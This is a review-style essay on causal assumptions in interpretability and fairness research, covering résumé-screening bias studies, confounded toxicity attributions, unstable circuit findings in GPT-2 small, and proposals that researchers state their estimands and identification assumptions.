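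In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) apply path-specific effects to language models that screen résumés. They classify education and work experience as legitimate qualifications, and names and addresses as proxies for a protected attribute such as race. They argue that inserting names into existing résumés breaks the natural relationships between these features, so they generated 60,800 résumés for five occupations from US population statistics. In these résumés, education, experience, names and home states are correlated roughly as they are among real workers.

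Yu and colleagues tested eight models and found five patterns of discrimination that overall differences in scores did not reveal. Since qualifications and proxies can influence each other, the effect of each depends on which one changes first, and the researchers average over the two orders. Their résumés record work experience only as a number of years, and they treat all of it as a permitted influence. The problem of a career break that acts through both routes therefore does not arise in their data, though it may in a real company.

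Their method estimates averages over a population and doesn't show what any particular applicant would have been like. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, can answer questions about individuals because they invent the applicants. They write down a causal model in which gender affects education and work experience, and a language model turns the resulting facts into a CV. To change an applicant's gender, they keep all the random inputs, recompute everything that depends on gender, and generate a new CV with the temperature at zero.

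The resulting counterfactuals are exact for this artificial world, which makes them useful for testing explanation methods. But they apply to a real applicant only if the invented causal model is also true of her. Toker and colleagues also found that commercial language models were much less sensitive to demographic attributes, probably because of training meant to reduce bias.

*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2018) tries to recover counterfactuals for real individuals. The method infers hidden traits from the data and uses them to correct the variables that the sensitive attribute influenced along unfair paths. Such methods depend on strong assumptions. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) argues that well-known experiments by Chiappa and by Nabi and Shpitser on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of income records, did not meet the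 conditions that guarantee identifiability.

### Topics and toxicity in prompt sets

The world also influences which prompts researchers use. People write about politics more angrily than about cooking, so topic and tone may be correlated in a set of real prompts. Suppose one component of a network responds to politics and raises the score of an insult by 1, while another responds to hostile wording and raises it by 2. In one prompt set, 80% of the hostile prompts and 20% of the friendly ones are political.

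If a researcher pairs hostile and friendly prompts at random, patching the politics component changes the score by 0.6 on average. If the researcher pairs only prompts about the same topic, the average change is 0. The hostility component has an effect of 2 with either pairing. These numbers are exact, but the politics component seems to matter for hostility only because of how the researcher paired the prompts.

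*Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in two language models, Bloomz 1B7 and Phi-3-mini. The models completed prompts from a public dataset on toxic language, and GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's replies and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. The researchers then sorted the prompts automatically into three topic groups. The rates of toxic replies in the three groups were 8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5% for Bloomz, and 5.9%, 4.8% and 5.0% for Phi-3-mini.

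Fotouhi and colleagues recorded activations during ordinary runs instead of patching them, and estimated how much of the prompts' effect on toxicity went through each MLP (25 in Bloomz and 33 in Phi-3-mini). They did this once without adjusting for topic and once with weights that made topic statistically unrelated to the content of the prompts. The adjusted contributions were spread more evenly over the MLPs, especially in Bloomz. The researchers conclude that toxicity is less localised than it had seemed.

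This evidence is preliminary. The toxicity rates differed little between topics, and the researchers left the obvious check, disabling the MLPs they had identified, for future work. Their method also assumes that any prompt could occur with any activation, but the prompt determines a network's activations. To reduce this problem, they compressed both prompts and activations to 25 numbers.

Their causal graph also has an arrow from the topic directly to the toxicity of the reply. A network's graph has no such arrow, because the topic can affect the reply only through the prompt. The topic can still distort the estimates when a compressed summary replaces the full text, since the summary may omit something the network responds to. With full access, researchers can avoid this by patching between prompts on the same topic, and they can write friendly political prompts if the dataset has none.

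Researchers with full intervention access still have to decide whether a component that responds to politics should count as part of the mechanism for toxicity. If they want its average effect in actual use, they also need to know how often users write each kind of prompt, which they cannot learn from the network.

Later work shows that prompt sets can affect entire circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examines circuits found with attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. When the researchers drew new samples from the same prompts, the method often selected different connections, and the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour less well than those found when the data was varied in other ways. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less. The researchers did not isolate the effect of topic, and they note that a few connections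 close to the cut-off might explain some of the instability.

### Networks that nobody trained

Researchers may also want to know where a mechanism came from, such as whether a model would still have a certain circuit if its developers had left some documents out of the training data. This question is about a different network, which may not exist, so no experiment on the existing network's activations can answer it.

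Like the question about the job applicant, this question has two readings. The first is about deleting a document from the training data, which resembles changing the name on a CV. The second is about a world in which nobody ever wrote the document. In that world, the texts that quote, translate or reply to it would not exist either, and working out what people would have written instead requires a causal model of the world.

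Developers can test the effect of deleting documents from the training data by training a new model without them. A number called the seed usually determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. With the same seed and sufficiently reproducible software, a developer could repeat the original training run exactly. But removing a document leaves a gap in the order. The developer can move the later documents up to fill it, which changes every later training step, or leave it empty. The two methods may produce different networks, so "the same run without these documents" is ambiguous until someone chooses between them.

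Suppose many models are trained with different seeds, and a circuit develops in 80% of runs with the documents and in 50% of runs without them. The documents then raise the probability of the circuit by 30 percentage points, and this average doesn't depend on how the runs are paired.

Comparing training runs with and without the documents does not settle whether a particular model has the circuit because of them. If the circuit appears in 80% of runs with the documents and 50% of runs without them, the chance that this model would have lacked the circuit without the documents could be anywhere from 37.5% (0.3/0.8) to 62.5% (0.5/0.8). Narrowing this range requires a coupling, a rule that matches runs with the documents to runs without them. Pairing runs that start from the same initial weights is a natural choice, but it still assumes that the paired network is the counterfactual version of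 this one.

Researchers also need a rule for recognising the same circuit in another network, because head 9 in layer 9 may do something else there. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that most circuit findings lack evidence that the circuit exists under another seed or earlier in training. It cites a 2025 study by Rivière and Trott of attention heads that help distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word. The layers with the most important heads varied between seeds. In other studies it cites, the models varied even in their general strategy and behaved differently in unusual cases.

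Some mechanisms are more consistent. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites several studies that found similar circuits, such as induction heads, in models of different kinds and sizes. If a circuit develops in nearly every run both with and without the documents, the documents can have made the difference in only a few runs, whichever coupling is chosen.

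Comparisons can also exaggerate the differences between networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that sparse autoencoders trained on the same language model and the same data, but with different seeds, often share fewer than half of their features. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare ones vary a great deal. Before concluding that a second language model lacks a feature, a researcher should therefore check whether the feature also disappears when a new autoencoder is trained on the first model.

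Few models allow such comparisons. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that other seeds and earlier versions are unavailable for most language models, and names Pythia and OLMo 2 as options for researchers who need them. It adds that existing models are not a representative sample of possible models, because companies and researchers trained them for their own purposes. Even a mechanism found in every available model might therefore result partly from data or methods that the developers happened to share.

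## Which assumptions researchers state, and whether unique answers are needed

Many answers so far have depended on a choice of comparison prompt, graph or sampler, and readers can account for these choices only if researchers report them. When economists claim a causal effect, they customarily state early on which assumptions connect their data to it, so critics know what to examine. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should do the same, and they check how many already do.

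### What published papers disclose

Lin and Liu chose ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing (training a simple classifier to read a concept from activations). None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Three included a partial sensitivity analysis, but none tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted the claim.

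Lin and Liu object most to researchers who offer a good validation score in place of an argument. Two different circuits may both reproduce a behaviour almost perfectly, and the score does not show which one the network uses. Five of the papers relied on such scores, and three more did so with caveats. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept the score separate from the argument. One of them was the paper by Makelov and colleagues on dormant pathways.

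For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions that usually go unstated:

- the chosen components include every pathway that matters,
- the patch does not switch on a dormant pathway, and
- the metric captures the behaviour in question.

Researchers can measure the effect of a patch without any of these assumptions. The assumptions matter when researchers then claim that the component is part of *the* mechanism. Experiments can at least partly test the first two. The third also depends on what the researcher means by the behaviour, which no experiment can determine.

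Two people then coded a larger set of 30 papers and again recorded no section on assumptions. This is weak evidence, because they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract rarely reveals which sections a paper contains. They agreed on how much a paper disclosed in only 57% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but a vague coding rule would also produce low agreement. Either 19 or 26 papers substituted a validation score for an argument, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements.

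The closer reading of ten papers is therefore the better evidence, although one person did the coding and the sample was small and hand-picked. Lin and Liu don't offer it as an estimate for the whole field. They propose that authors should:

1. say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim,
2. name the strategy that supports it,
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing each,
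4. test each core assumption, or say how sensitive the result is to it or what finding would count against it, and
5. explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

They illustrate this with the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, and criticize Wang and colleagues for never addressing the possibility of parallel pathways. The criticism seems fair for pathways that a patch itself activates, but Wang and colleagues did search for backup heads.

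Lin and Liu say the rule applies only to papers that use causal language, in answer to researchers who may object that interpretability is engineering and needs no such formalities. They concede that the new sections could become boilerplate and want reviewers to watch for this.

The fourth requirement is the hardest to satisfy with boilerplate. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) gives examples of suitable tests for the claim that a model's explanation of its own decision draws on the cue that influenced the decision. A few components may seem important for the explanation only because they matter for writing fluent text of any kind. A direction in the activations may also encode the cue even though the network never uses that direction to write the explanation. The proposed control is a second direction, fitted to randomly shuffled labels. The claim fails unless changing the real direction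 affects the explanation more than changing the control does.

### Naming the explanations that remain

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify three things:

- the **estimand**, which is the exact quantity they want to know,
- the **intervention class**, which is the set of edits they allow, and
- the **equivalence class**, which is the set of explanations that their evidence cannot tell apart.

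"This layer represents refusal", for instance, leaves open whether the estimand is a correlation or the effect of an edit.

The equivalence class depends on the intervention class. In the tiny network where nodes A and B both copy the input, the equivalence class shrank from three explanations to one when researchers could also force a node to 1. If a paper reported all three items, readers would know how much the experiment had left open even if all its assumptions were true. Lin and Liu do not directly ask for this in their list.

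The pilot study by Joshi and colleagues also suggests that careful wording cannot replace such a statement. They found that readers could take 53.5% of claims as stronger than the evidence, or 47.0% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" do not count. When seven language models classified the same claims under fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. Readers can disagree about what "encodes" means, so they need to see the quantity itself.

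### Explanations as statistical estimates

Even when researchers know a network fully, they test an explanation on a limited number of prompts and edits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes treating explanations as estimates with a margin of error. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity because they had not corrected for testing so many points.

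In this proposal, an interpretability task consists of a distribution μ of causal questions about the network, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure D of error. The overall error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q drawn from μ of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The task is identifiable if one permitted explanation has a lower error than all others, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. Researchers who have only a sample of questions and prompts should report the whole range of explanations compatible with that sample. More data will narrow the range, but explanations that are equally accurate on every question in μ will all remain. Choosing between them requires new questions or a smaller set of permitted explanations.

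The paper also describes a test for results that mean nothing. A researcher applies the same method to B copies of the network with random weights and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In one experiment, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of the language model BERT much better than chance, but no layer's results differed significantly from those of 20 randomised copies. When the classifiers predicted parts of speech, the middle layers still passed the test. The test helps reject explanations that a method would find in any network, but two incompatible explanations can both pass it.

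*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured how much circuits vary in practice. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching a connection had a standard deviation of about half its mean across prompts. With attribution patching, a fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Each exact effect is free of measurement error for its pair of prompts, so the first figure reflects real differences between prompts, and the average is a poor estimate of the effect on any single prompt.

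The researchers then drew 100 new samples from the same set of prompts and searched for a circuit in each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their connections. It was about 0.8 when they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

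Changing the search settings could matter much more. For the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one configuration produced a circuit of 28 connections and another produced one of 10. Their predictions differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of inputs, so they were about equally good, but they had only three connections in common. On the indirect object task, two circuits shared only one connection. That result is less informative because both circuits' predictions differed from the model's on at least 69% of inputs, so neither explained much.

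In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined whether such differences affect the conclusions by varying seven choices in the search for GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, including the metric, the type of ablation and the comparison prompts. All the options came from published software. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how large the circuit was, as a company might report under the EU's AI Act. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and two statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) described a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) described a small one mainly in the late layers.

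Part of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by their layers, 27.1% of pairs disagreed, against 38.2% for random circuits. The method therefore finds some real structure, but not reliably enough for two auditors to be confident of reaching the same conclusion. The study covers one model and one task, and a third of the circuits had just 10 of the network's 32,491 connections.

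*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* warns that the instability in these studies does not prove that circuits are unidentifiable. Some of it may be sampling noise, which more prompts would reduce, or approximation error. In Mahale's study, though, using the same sample of prompts throughout would have lowered the disagreement only from 73.2% to 73.1%, while using the same metric would have lowered it to 59.4%. Two analysts who use different metrics or comparison prompts contradict each other only if they leave those settings out of their claims, so that one writes "the early layers do this" and the other writes "the late layers do this".

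### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues found thousands of cases in small networks where two explanations of the same network pass every test their proponents set. They describe two reactions to this.

On the pragmatic view, an explanation is valuable if engineers can use it to predict and change a model's behavior, even if another explanation works equally well. Wu and colleagues defended their disputed directions in GPT-2 partly on these grounds. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in terms of different quantities but make identical predictions. Methods without any guarantee of uniqueness have also had practical successes, such as finding concepts in a chess program that helped grandmasters improve.

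Other researchers want a unique answer, especially from anyone who claims to understand a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a programme called ambitious interpretability, which aims for a transparent, predictive theory of a model's internal algorithms. Someone with that aim can't accept two theories that describe different algorithms for the same part of the model.

The same problem affects claims about new inputs. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task means little unless it rules out other internal explanations that would also pass but fail in use. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and classifiers built on sparse autoencoders that fail on different data.

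*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives a general form of this argument. Let o be everything observed, p(o) its distribution, and z a hidden attribute. The model p(o)·q(z | o) fits the observations perfectly for any rule q that links them to the attribute, so accurate predictions do not show that an explanation in terms of z is correct. This matters little for activations, which researchers can read and change, but more for attributes such as an intention to deceive, which the program does not store under that name.

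A pragmatist can reply that even if only one explanation passes every test on old prompts, it may still fail on new ones, and the way to find out is to try them. This seems right, but the comparison with physics still fails. The two versions of mechanics predict the same result for every possible experiment, whereas many rival explanations of a network predict the same results only for the experiments already run. Forcing two neurons to 0, for example, was enough to separate the rival labellings of the XOR network's output. When an available experiment can separate two explanations, there is no good reason to accept both without running it.

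A unique explanation seems unnecessary when no experiment within the scope of the claim can separate the remaining explanations, as long as the claim holds under all of them. Joshi and colleagues similarly say that different uses require different degrees of identification. Steering a model towards a concept may require finding only the right group of dimensions, while editing one piece of knowledge requires separating the individual elements. An engineer can safely say "this edit makes the model refuse these requests" while several accounts of refusal remain open. Claiming "this is how the model refuses" means choosing one account, so it requires evidence against the others.

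### Rewriting a typical claim

Papers often contain sentences of the form "head H mediates behaviour B". For the Name Mover head L9H9 in GPT-2 small, a full version has to fill in these details:

| Choice | What the researcher did |
|---|---|
| Graph | Treated each head and MLP as a node, and changed everything L9H9 sends to later components |
| Prompts | Used 1,000 pairs of indirect object sentences |
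| Comparison input | Kept the sentence structure but used three unrelated names |
| Direction of patching | Inserted the comparison activation into the clean run (noising) |
| Metric | Subtracted the other name's score from the correct name's score |

The claim then becomes: "In GPT-2 small, we replaced the output of L9H9 with its output on a prompt that has the same structure but three unrelated names, and let all later components respond. This lowered the correct name's lead by 0.294 on average across 1,000 indirect object prompts." Patching in the other direction (denoising) would give 2.575, almost nine times as much, so a reader who did not know the direction could badly misjudge the head's importance.

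The longer sentence does not depend on the circuit being complete or on L9H9 being the only head with this role. Researchers who make a broader claim can state the further assumptions it depends on. For example, to extend the average to all sentences of this type, they would need to say how they sampled the 1,000 pairs and report a margin of error. They could also name a result that would count against the broader claim, such as an average drop close to zero on sentence templates they had not yet tried.
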